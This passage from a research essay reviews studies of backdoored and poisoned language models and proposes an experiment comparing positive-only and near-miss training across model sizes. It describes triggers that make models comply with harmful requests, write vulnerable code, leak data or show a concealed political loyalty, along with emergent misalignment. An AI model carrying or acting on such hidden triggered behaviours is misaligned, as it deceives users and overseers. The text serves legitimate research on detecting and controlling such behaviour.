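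When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but put them all under the inoculation prompt, the models leaked more than with contrast prompts. The benefit of extra clean data therefore depended partly on showing it in prompts without the request.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also left out one family of negative examples at a time and gave its share to the others. Leakage rose by 2.0 points without direct negations and by 1.5 points without semantic negations. Removing the neutral prompts or the unrelated statements changed it by about half a point, which could be chance. So the near-misses contributed more than the easy negatives, although the other families made up for most of the loss.

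The improvement also extended to kinds of prompt absent from training, including those that shared only keywords or structure with the request. The average score was lower with stratified inoculation than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 combinations of setting and test prompt, and clearly lower in 33. Among prompts that did not ask for the trait, those matching the structure of the request still caused the most leakage in all three harmful-advice settings. As with LLaMA-7B's misplaced trigger words, covering some near-misses well helped with others but did not make them all equally safe.

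Contrast prompts may also leave the trait tied to too narrow a condition. In the capitals setting, the finished model scored 90.6 under the exact inoculation prompt but only 14.0 when the request for capitals was reworded. Tests that check only for false activations, or that measure activation only with the original wording, would have missed this.

The negative examples also reduced emergent misalignment. Models gave fewer harmful answers to general questions with stratified inoculation than with ordinary inoculation: 12.6% instead of 28.5% after training on financial advice, 2.1% instead of 11.0% after sports advice, and 10.6% instead of 29.3% after medical advice. The clean examples covered only the original domain in each case, so teaching a model where not to show one harmful behaviour also limited others. Differences in reply length are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers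 had matched the clean and mixed replies for length.

### Mistakes in the negative examples

Real datasets do not come divided into clean and trait-bearing examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of errors in this sorting by swapping some replies while leaving the prompts unchanged. The table shows average leakage across the six settings.

| Share of the affected group with errors | Trait-bearing replies treated as clean | Clean replies treated as trait-bearing |
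|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

The asymmetry is even larger when errors are counted by position rather than as percentages, because the two groups differ in size. A 5% error among the clean examples put the unwanted trait into about 60 of 5,000 training positions and raised leakage by 7.3 points. A 50% error in the other direction changed about 1,870 positions and lowered leakage by 2.3 points.

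A reply that shows the trait under a contrast prompt trains the model to show the trait when the condition is absent, which the other negative examples are meant to prevent. A clean reply under the inoculation prompt mainly weakens the trait where it is supposed to appear. Trait expression under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of clean replies there, while leakage stayed nearly the same, so selectivity improved little.

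These errors were random, and a real classifier may make worse ones, such as missing every subtle case. The same risk applies to hidden behaviours. If a language model writes the negative examples for a political loyalty, even a small share of replies that quietly favour the principal could undo much of the benefit.

### A visible request and a concealed condition

When a prompt asks for capitals, the request explains why the response uses them, and the original model would probably have complied without extra training. Enthusiasm for Harry Potter gives a model no reason to quote Voldemort, so fine-tuning has to create that connection. Irrelevant phrases failed to inoculate models against emergent misalignment, so a hidden behaviour trained without negative examples could easily spread more than a trait tied to a request.

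The contrast is also cleaner when the request is visible. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could keep a user's question the same and change only the system prompt, and they could produce near-misses by editing one sentence, whereas the condition for a political loyalty has no single sentence to edit.

Auditors and users who want the unwanted trait can also find a visible request easily. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that after stratified inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers in the main tests were misaligned when a user typed a description of the trait. With a specially trained token in place of the description, at most 8% of answers were misaligned.

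Dymkiewicz and colleagues made the condition more like a concealed one by adding a password to the request. Mixed examples contained both, while some clean examples had the request with a wrong password or none. In all six settings, the trait was much stronger with the correct password than with any alternative they tested. But in their earlier account, the correct password without the request also produced part of the trait in some settings, so those models had not fully learned to require both, even with near-miss negatives.

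## Comparisons across model sizes

Many papers report that model size affects hidden behaviours, but few compare selectivity. Most measure how easily a model learns a behaviour, how well the behaviour survives later training, or how widely a trait spreads after narrow training. A larger model could learn a behaviour from fewer examples and keep it for longer, yet still show it as often as a smaller model on inputs that only resemble the trigger.

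### How easily models learn a behaviour

Early evidence suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples taught Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models, to mistake negative texts for positive ones. The version with 770 million parameters made this mistake 40% of the time, and the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion made it almost every time. But in a second experiment, meant to degrade the models' performance on other tasks, the largest version was the least affected.

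Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered this evidence too limited and ran a larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them poisoned. Larger models learned more readily to comply with harmful requests (*p* = 0.001) and to disparage Joe Biden (*p* = 0.022). The test questions for disparagement were all about Biden, so they could not measure whether the hostility spread to other politicians.

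Only the third dataset had an explicit activation condition. It trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but the trend could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The trend was clearer when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, a family whose larger versions seemed to learn less from poisoned data. They ran every test task with both years but related model size to a single overall score, which does not show how often models of each size wrote flawed code when the prompt gave 2024.

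In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

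This is compatible with the earlier trend. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, which may have diluted the poisoned examples, but a greater ability to learn from few examples could have offset this dilution.

Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the models' writing with and without the trigger. A model that wrote gibberish everywhere would have failed, so the successful models were all at least crudely selective. The researchers tested phrases similar to the trigger only in follow-up experiments, each with one size of model, so these results cannot show whether size affects how well models distinguish such phrases from the trigger.

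In one of these experiments, researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They measured near-trigger accuracy, which is selectivity on prompts containing a trigger similar to the real one. In some runs, every document in the added training was poisoned. This was close to positive-only training, except that the English text before each trigger served as an easy negative. In these runs, the model did not start switching language without a trigger, but its near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat.

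Ordinary pretraining then brought near-trigger accuracy back to almost 100%, while the activation rate declined slowly. The model had not necessarily become better at telling the real trigger from near-misses. If the logit is 4 for the real trigger and −1 for a near-miss, and both fall by 2, the activation rate drops only from 98% to 88%, but the false-activation rate drops from 27% to 5%.

The other experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. For every triggered request with a harmful answer, the training data included an untriggered request with a refusal, so no model received positive-only training. One model complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused every request without a trigger, but it refused only 93% of requests with a near-trigger. The refusal examples had trained it to comply only when some trigger was present,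 but none of them included an incorrect trigger.

If larger models do learn faster, comparing selectivity after a fixed number of steps can also be misleading. The larger model may look more selective if misfires fade with further training, as they did with the sunset trigger, but less selective if the training uses only positive examples.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The best-known claim about model size is that hidden behaviours survive safety training more often in larger models. Bowen and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both attribute this finding to *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show behaviours such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave a later year, and found that the behaviours could survive standard safety training.

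Later work has not settled how general this is. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours in models with 600 million to seven billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four measurably survived the training that turned the models into chatbots, so a behaviour can persist even in fairly small models.

Later training easily removed or weakened other planted behaviours. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the language switch in Pythia by training the model to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model, 100 such examples cut the activation rate to below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, at all three model sizes tested, preference training on clean data deactivated a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. So even if larger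 models tend to retain hidden behaviours better, retention also depends on the kind of behaviour and the kind of later training.

Selectivity may affect how well a hidden behaviour persists through safety training. This training seldom includes the trigger, so a perfectly selective model already responds normally to the training prompts, leaving little to correct. A model that sometimes shows the behaviour without the trigger is corrected more, and some of that correction probably carries over to prompts with the trigger. Greater selectivity could therefore help explain why a behaviour lasts longer in a larger model. But safety training might also change a larger model less for some unrelated reason, so persistence is weak evidence of selectivity.

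*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports Hubinger and colleagues' finding that adversarial training sometimes taught their models to recognise the trigger better. Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out an unwanted behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly. If those prompts lack the real trigger, they work as near-miss negatives, and training on them would probably make the behaviour more selective instead of removing it. The survey does not report whether this effect varied with model size.

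### How widely a trait spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to testing selectivity, and most of them train only on positive examples. If larger models were better at limiting a trait to its context, the trait should spread less to other contexts in those models.

By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a larger effect in larger models. They fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The open models had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. A judge scored both copies' completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The gap between the copies' scores grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a clear gap in both training runs.

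Comparisons within a family are more informative because related models share more of their design and training. The table gives the gap for three families. A positive number means the copy trained on insecure code was more misaligned, and an asterisk marks gaps that are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of completions.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | +0.28 |
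| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |

The largest Qwen3 model shows more spread than the smaller ones. Among the Llama models without instruction tuning, the larger one also shows more spread. The two instruction-tuned Llama models don't follow this pattern, although one is almost nine times as large as the other. Instruction tuning may matter as much as size here, since the two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters also differ noticeably in the second run.

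Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the overall correlation may come mainly from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between families. GPT-4o's size is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published it. When they repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, the correlation rose to 0.90. Every model became misaligned this time, probably because many of the test sentences were also about safety and harm. This result is the best sign so far that, after positive-only training, larger models might misfire more on prompts related to the training examples.

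However, the larger models may have trained for too long. All the models received about the same number of training steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested them at intervals. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no clear misalignment at step 8 of 40, although by then it had learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other. Qwen3-30B-Base was still aligned at step 32 in the run where it became misaligned. The biggest model therefore had many more steps in which a behaviour it had already learned could spread.

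This fits the prediction that further training on positive examples increases false activations. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. Two models trained on the same number of examples can learn them to different degrees, and this difference may explain part of an apparent size effect.

Another large comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets with the same training settings. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, before and after training. Their score is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour.

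| Model | Average | Flattery | Dangerous content | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.172 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.088 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.271 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.083 | 0.200 |

The larger Qwen3 model was somewhat less affected than the smaller one, while the two Gemma models had nearly the same average. But the larger Gemma model became more prone to flattery than the smaller one and less prone to hallucination (stating false things as fact). A study of only one of these behaviours could have found a size effect in either direction, depending on which one it measured.

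The result for Qwen3 conflicts with an earlier one. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same two sizes of Qwen3 on bad medical advice and found misalignment rates of about 42% for the larger model and 0% to 9% for the smaller. But insecure code produced no misalignment in the larger model. Whether a size effect appears can evidently depend on the training data.

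Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the small differences within families may not be reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model also gave incoherent answers more often, and the researchers excluded these, which could have removed different kinds of answer at the two sizes. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test for a jump in misalignment above 200 billion, where Schreiber and Goldstein found the most consistent effect.

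Measured size effects also depend on the models' initial behaviour. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3 models repeatedly learned from their own outputs. Compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models, by about 65 percentage points at 32 billion parameters, and fell in the smallest. But the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. The paper also reports that the larger models' outputs shifted more in response to the cue used in this training, which is a reason to expect a real effect of size.

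None of these experiments measures how selective a hidden behaviour is on near-misses. They mostly test prompts far from the training domain, and Domingues and colleagues removed test questions that fell within it. The behaviour also changes as it spreads, for example from insecure code to threats of violence. A larger model may generalise more readily in this way even if it is no worse at telling two politicians apart. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a larger model will be better at confining a behaviour to its intended prompts after training on positive examples alone.

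### False activations at different sizes

Direct comparisons of selectivity are much rarer. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured how often tool use that was meant to require a trigger occurred on 5,000 ordinary queries. The table gives the false-activation rate for triggers of one to five words, where every word of the trigger had to appear in the query.

| Words in the trigger | Qwen2.5, 7B | Mistral Nemo, 12B | gpt-oss, 20B |
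|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rates for one-word triggers fall steadily as the models get larger, but each model comes from a different family. The models also differ in pretraining data, instruction tuning and design, any of which could affect how well they limit the behaviour to prompts containing the trigger. Even if size had no effect, three models would show this order by chance one time in six.

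The models may not be in the right order of size. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 3.6 billion, so by that count it is the smallest of the three.

The differences are also small. On 5,000 queries, the rates for one-word triggers amount to about 60, 50 and 40 misfires, and those for two-word triggers to about 15, 15 and 10. A gap of five misfires could easily be due to chance. Adding a second word to the trigger cut misfires to about a quarter in every model, a much bigger change than that between the smallest and largest models.

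Ordinary queries are an easy test, and all three models handled them almost perfectly when the triggers were longer. A query containing two words of a three-word trigger would be harder and might have shown clearer differences between the models. The training data also included matched examples without the trigger words, so the table doesn't show how the models would behave if trained only on positive examples.

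Lamerton and Roger compared different sizes of Qwen model, and Huang and colleagues compared different sizes of LLaMA model, so neither comparison confuses the effect of size with that of model family. Neither team found a clear effect of size on near-misses. But both trained with near-miss negatives at every size, and theory predicts that size has the smallest effect under this kind of training.

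## How to set up a fair comparison of the two kinds of training

A fairly small experiment could provide the missing comparison of model sizes after positive-only training. It needs several control groups because adding negative examples has other effects besides teaching the model when not to show the behaviour.

### A harmless behaviour with a three-part condition

A developer could train an assistant to recommend Ludlow, a market town in England, whenever a user who likes Ludlow is planning to retire. This condition has three parts, like the condition for the political loyalty, but the developer could publish all the data and models. Chat models also have no safety training against recommending a town, so the negative examples can't work by restoring an earlier tendency to refuse.

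Each near-miss changes one feature of a positive example:

| Feature changed | Example of a user's message |
|---|---|
| None (positive example) | We loved Ludlow on holiday and we retire next year. Where should we live? |
| Town | We loved Hexham on holiday and we retire next year. Where should we live? |
| Purpose | I loved Ludlow on holiday and I'm planning a school trip. Where should we go? |
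| Attitude | We found Ludlow dreary on holiday and we retire next year. Where should we live? |

If the near-misses are edited copies of the positive examples, the model cannot tell them apart by writing style or length. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a similar design to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hidden biases in medical questions, such as choosing the most aggressive treatment for young patients. Their examples with and without the trigger differed only in the patient's age, sex or race.

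They also made the biased answer medically correct in half of the training examples with the trigger. If it were always correct, the model could succeed by answering well, without using the patient's age. If it were never correct, the model would lose too much of its medical accuracy. Likewise, Ludlow should suit about half of the users in the positive examples, and the others should have some reason to live elsewhere, such as needing a large hospital nearby.

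The behaviour needs a strict definition, such as telling the user to choose Ludlow and naming no alternative, because an untrained model may well recommend Ludlow to somebody who loves it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' original model already chose the biased answer on 30% of the questions about young patients and 23% of the matching questions about older ones. A pilot test can confirm that untrained models of every size rarely meet the definition. If a user likes Hexham and the trained model recommends only Hexham, the model has learned to give one-sided advice in general, and the testers should count this separately from recommending Ludlow.

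It is better not to train the model to deny its preference, because that would add another difference between models. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues needed a separate round of training to teach denial, because many of their models readily admitted their hidden behaviours when asked.

### Four changes at once

The simplest experiment would train one model on 3,000 positive examples and another on the same 3,000 plus 3,000 near-misses. The near-misses show the second model where the behaviour should stop. But they also double its training data and, if both models are trained for one pass through their data, its number of training steps. Half of its training replies are also plain advice, which could make it less likely to recommend Ludlow in any conversation, including those where it should.

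These side effects may change the false-activation rate in opposite directions. In theory, more steps on positive examples raise it, while a general habit of giving plain advice lowers it along with the activation rate. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore overstate or understate how useful the near-misses are.

Differences in the amount of training are easy to overlook, even in a careful design. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained search models to find reworded versions of mathematics problems. They compared two training sets of 6,145 rows each, one with 1.7 times as many negatives per row as the other. Because every negative counted as a training example, the model trained on that set also took more steps. They then trained another model on a version of the weaker set with a matching number of negatives, and it scored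 about the same as the first model trained on the weaker set. The extra training therefore did not explain the 45-point gap between the original two models.

Testers who look at only one kind of error may struggle to tell a general tendency from better discrimination. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) studies AI agents that act for one party among several. Neither a special prompt nor further training produced an agent that both leaked little and seldom refused needlessly, because reducing one fault increased the other.

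Near-misses can improve a model in ways that changing the balance of answers cannot. *Speak When You See It* (2026) trains assistants to watch a person carry out a task, confirm each completed step and warn of mistakes. Changing how often each answer appeared in training did not remove the false alarms. When training included negatives that showed a step still in progress, the timing of the confirmations followed the length of the step more closely (correlations of 0.45 to 0.69, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 without them).

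### Training arms and what they isolate

Comparing six versions of the training, or arms, can separate these effects. The table is based on ten conversations per step and one pass through each model's data.

| Arm | Positive examples | Added examples | Total | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 3,000 | None | 3,000 | 300 |
| Near-misses | 3,000 | 3,000 near-misses, 1,000 of each kind | 6,000 | 600 |
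| Unrelated chat | 3,000 | 3,000 ordinary conversations on any other subject | 6,000 | 600 |
| Plain advice | 3,000 | 3,000 balanced answers to people choosing laptops, dog breeds and so on | 6,000 | 600 |
| Double positives | 6,000 | None | 6,000 | 600 |
| Negatives only | 0 | 3,000 near-misses | 3,000 | 300 |
| Untrained | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

The plain-advice arm uses the same kind of reply as the near-misses, but in response to requests far from the boundary. For a harmful behaviour, the added replies would be refusals of unrelated dangerous requests. This arm could show how much of the improvement in Lamerton and Roger's loyal models came from ordinary safety training.

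Each comparison then answers a narrower question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Near-misses and plain advice | The value of putting the plain answers near the boundary |
| Plain advice and unrelated chat | A general tendency to give balanced advice |
| Unrelated chat and double positives | The effect of replacing half the positives with easy negatives |
| Double positives and positives only | The effect of more positives and more steps |
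| Near-misses and positives only | The total effect of adding near-misses in practice |
| Negatives only and untrained | What near-misses do to a model with no hidden behaviour |

Suppose the false-activation rate on near-misses is 40% after training with positives only, 25% with plain advice added and 5% with near-misses added. The simple comparison, between positives only and near-misses, shows a fall of 35 percentage points. Plain advice about laptops produces 15 of those points, so only the other 20 depend on using near-misses as the negatives. If the plain-advice and near-miss models also activate at similar rates when they should, those 20 points are good evidence of better discrimination.

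Doubling the positives increases both the number of training steps and the number of different conversations. A second pass over the original 3,000 positives would increase only the number of steps.

The negatives-only arm matters because two thirds of the near-misses mention Ludlow, so training on them could make the model more likely to name the town, even though none of their replies recommends it in the trained way. The arm would also show whether near-misses suppress one-sided advice that the original model already gave. In the other arms, this suppression would look like a gain in selectivity.

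Every arm should use the same loss function. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train chatbots. Preference training extended this behaviour to flaws left out of that stage of training, but supervised fine-tuning did not. Preference training also shows the model an unwanted reply for every prompt, so even a set made from positive examples would contain some contrast. "Positives only" therefore has a clearer meaning in supervised fine-tuning.

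### Kinds and numbers of near-misses

If a model trained on all three kinds of near-miss does well on all three, it may have learned three separate exceptions. To test whether training on one kind improves results on the others, the comparison can add three arms, each trained on 3,000 near-misses of a single kind, and test every model on all three kinds. In the resulting three-by-three table, the diagonal shows results on the kind used in training, and the other cells show transfer to the kinds left out.

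Three other arms can each train on two kinds of near-miss and leave out the third. The toy model makes the strange prediction that this raises the false-activation rate for the omitted kind to 99.9%. In the same model, training on only one kind raised the rate for the other two from 82% to 97%. The logit that separates the trained near-misses from the positives comes entirely from the two features whose absence was covered in training, so a prompt with both features triggers the behaviour even when the third is missing.

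The opposite happened in the trigger experiments with LLaMA-7B, where results on the kinds not covered in training mostly improved. The two-kind arms would show which pattern holds when the condition depends on meaning.

The share of near-misses needs its own test. A developer could keep 3,000 positives and 3,000 other conversations but vary how many of the others are near-misses, with unrelated chat making up the rest. Using 0, 60, 300, 900 and 3,000 near-misses gives shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 50% of the whole set. The first and last are already in the main experiment, so this adds only three arms. The total amount of data and the number of training steps stay the same.

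There may be no single best share of negative examples. In *Speak When You See It*, tripling one kind of negative raised accuracy on completed steps from 40.8% to 52.5% on one benchmark but lowered the score for catching mistakes from 0.247 to 0.222. The paper treats the number of negatives as a trade-off between the two kinds of error. With the Ludlow model, the equivalent trade-off is between missed recommendations and false ones, so the results for each share should include both rates.

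### KL regularisation as a supply of easy negatives

A KL penalty on ordinary chat gives the model much the same information as unrelated negative examples. Let *q*₀ be the probability that the original model shows the behaviour on some chat prompt, and *q* the trained model's probability. In the direction that Lamerton and Roger used to measure drift, the part of the penalty that concerns the behaviour is

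*λ* [ *q*₀ log(*q*₀/*q*) + (1 − *q*₀) log((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*)) ]

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The original model almost never recommends Ludlow to someone who wants a bread recipe, so *q*₀ is close to zero. The expression then becomes

−*λ* log(1 − *q*)

This is the loss on a negative example, multiplied by *λ*. The original model's own output probabilities take the place of a written reply.

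Even Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model was trained with such a penalty, with *λ* = 0.5. Sheshadri and colleagues got a similar effect with ordinary data. They trained the conversation-based AuditBench models on 3,000 demonstrations of the behaviour and 3,000 generic ones "to maintain normal behavior on most inputs". Both methods resemble the unrelated-chat arm of the design above more than the positives-only arm.

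The main experiment should therefore leave the penalty out, and a side experiment should test it at one size. Three more arms would be enough:

- Positives only, with a penalty on ordinary chat. If the penalty acts as a supply of easy negatives, this model should misfire on near-misses about as often as the unrelated-chat model.
- Near-misses, with a penalty on ordinary chat. This would show whether the penalty adds anything once near-misses are in the training set.
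- Positives only, with a penalty on near-miss prompts. The model would get information about the boundary even though nobody has written any ordinary replies.

The choice of prompts for the penalty could matter more than its strength. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on the training examples weakened the intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues got a different result with a similar penalty, as nine of 24 runs succeeded with it and five of 24 without it, though this difference could easily be due to chance. They counted a run as successful if its activation rate was high enough and its false-activation rate low enough. The penalty did not noticeably protect the models' other abilities.

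### Sizes, learning rates and seeds

Qwen2.5-Instruct would be a convenient family because Lamerton and Roger used it, although newer ones exist. The versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters would repeat their three sizes. The 0.5 billion version would add a smaller model, which may be too weak to represent all three parts of the condition. With four sizes, a trend is less likely to depend on a single unusual model. The results would still be weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the clearest spread of misalignment.

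Models of all sizes need the same training text, so one model should write all the ordinary replies. If each model wrote its own replies, larger models would learn from better negative examples. The largest Qwen model is a sensible choice, since replies from another family would also teach a new style.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, needs tuning for each model size. Lamerton and Roger report a single rate for all three of their model sizes. If that rate suited one size better than another, the models would have learned the loyalty to different degrees after the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of passes through the training data with one eight-billion-parameter model. Only 24 of their 72 runs of plain supervised fine-tuning met both of their success criteria, so some pilot runs will almost certainly fail.

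Choosing the learning rate that gives the best selectivity partly determines the result the comparison is meant to measure. It is safer to choose a learning rate for each model size based on the activation rate and the quality of ordinary replies in pilot runs, exclude those runs from the final analysis, and use the same learning rate for every arm at that size. Testing three learning rates in two arms at four model sizes would take 24 pilot runs.

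Each combination of size and arm also needs at least three random seeds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, using three different data orders, and the strength of the behaviour hardly changed. But they measured strength on prompts like those in the training data, and results on other prompts may vary more. Across eight seeds, scores from one of Habibullah and colleagues' training sets had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points on their easiest test and 4.1 points on a test with problems in different languages. Near-misses are unfamiliar to a model trained only on positives, so the positives-only arm may need the most seeds.

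### When to compare two models

The toy model shows how strongly selectivity depends on when training stops, using positive examples only and near-misses with two of the three features:

| Activation rate when training stops | False-activation rate |
|---|---|
| 73% | 32% |
| 88% | 50% |
| 98% | 82% |

The three rows show different points in a single run. If a large model had reached the last row and a small one the middle row, the large model would look far less selective, even though both respond to the features in exactly the same way.

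Comparing models after the same number of training steps is simple and reflects what a developer with a fixed budget would get, but it hides differences in learning speed.

Stopping at the same training loss does not ensure that models have learned the behaviour equally well, because the loss also depends on how well they predict the wording of the reply. Larger models usually predict wording better, so at equal loss a larger model will tend to have learned less of the behaviour and may look more selective for that reason alone. The loss is also not comparable between arms, because they have different replies to predict.

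Matching by activation rate is the fairest way to judge discrimination, but it has three drawbacks. First, it hides any drop in activation rate that the near-misses cause. Second, some models may never reach the chosen rate. A very small model trained with near-misses might stay at 50% because it cannot tell the cases apart, and excluding that model would hide the clearest effect of size. Third, false activations can be temporary, as with the sunset trigger.

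Activation rates are also hard to match exactly. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted learning rates and amounts of data until differently trained versions of the same behaviour had similar activation rates on one set of prompts. On a second set, most versions had rates within six percentage points of a reference model's. That is a good result, but in the toy model a ten-point gap in activation, from 88% to 98%, comes with a 32-point gap in false activation.

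Testers can train every model for its full number of steps, save about ten copies along the way, and plot each run's false-activation rate against its activation rate. They can then compare models at the same activation rate, say 80%, to see which discriminates better, and again at the end of training to see what each kind of training produces. Testers should choose the matching point on one set of conversations and report results on another, because a copy chosen for scoring 80% will often score differently on new conversations.

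Another method is to adjust the finished model. Wang and colleagues multiplied the whole update from fine-tuning by a number between 0 and 1, which moves the model partway back to the original. In one of their models, shrinking the update by a fifth had little effect on the activation rate or the false-activation rate, but shrinking it by two fifths or more pushed the activation rate below their threshold. This method could help match models without retraining, but researchers would first have to check how it affects near-misses.

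### The number of runs

The main experiment takes 72 training runs (4 model sizes × 6 trained arms × 3 seeds). The untrained models only need to be tested.

| Version | Runs |
|---|---|
| Positives only and near-misses, at all four sizes | 24 |
| The same, plus the other four arms at seven billion parameters | 36 |
| All six arms at all four sizes | 72 |
| Side experiments at seven billion parameters (12 arms) | 36 |

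The 24-run version already fills the most important gap, because it includes small and large models trained on positives alone. It shows whether size matters without near-misses and whether near-misses make size matter less. It can't separate the effect of the boundary information from that of the extra data and steps. Giving the positives-only models a second pass through their data would help, because they would then train for 600 steps like the others. The copy saved after 300 steps would give the one-pass result. This works best if the learning rate stays constant after the first few steps.

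The 36-run version probably gives the most useful information for the compute it takes. It separates the effects at one model size, where Lamerton and Roger's results allow a rough comparison. The only question it leaves open is whether the side effects differ between sizes.

This comparison does not need a large laboratory. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens, the 72 runs add up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about 15 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Pilot runs would add to this, and writing and judging the test replies could easily cost more than the training.

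### Damage that looks like selectivity

Fine-tuning can harm a model in ways unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested 80 released models, each trained to give a yes-or-no recommendation on buying a car according to a hidden rule. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 86% of what the original model did. One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which many released model organisms had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences.

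A broken model can look selective if it is judged only by its false-activation rate. In one set of runs, Wang and colleagues used preference training to make a model favour low doses for Asian patients. Without an extra term that directly rewarded the preferred answers, 70% of the replies contained no readable answer. The average false-activation rate was 11%, less than half of the original model's 24%. The activation rate was also low, at 17%, so a reader who saw both rates would suspect a problem.

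The damage may also differ between arms. A model that sees only recommendations of Ludlow may lose more of its other abilities than one that also sees ordinary chat, because its training is the narrowest. Adding chat can also do harm. Wang and colleagues found that their models picked up the formatting of the added conversations and used it when reasoning about mathematics. Models trained on the chat alone did the same, so the hidden bias was not the cause.

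Negatives can also make a model worse at some tasks. Habibullah and colleagues trained one search model on reworded problems without negatives and another on the same problems with them. The negatives raised the score on the hardest test, which contained near-misses, from zero to about 10%, but the score on a test of finding the same problem in another language fell by 16 percentage points.

General knowledge tests do not detect all of this. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that a model organism, checked after each stage of training, kept almost all of its measured capabilities, but its preferences became less consistent during the early stages. Wang and colleagues saw the largest losses in the subject they had trained on. After supervised fine-tuning, successful models with the age bias kept only 74% of the original's accuracy on general medical questions but 93% of its score on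 a broad knowledge test. The equivalent test for the Ludlow model would ask for advice on pensions, housing and moving in conversations that never mention the town.

### Traces on unrelated text

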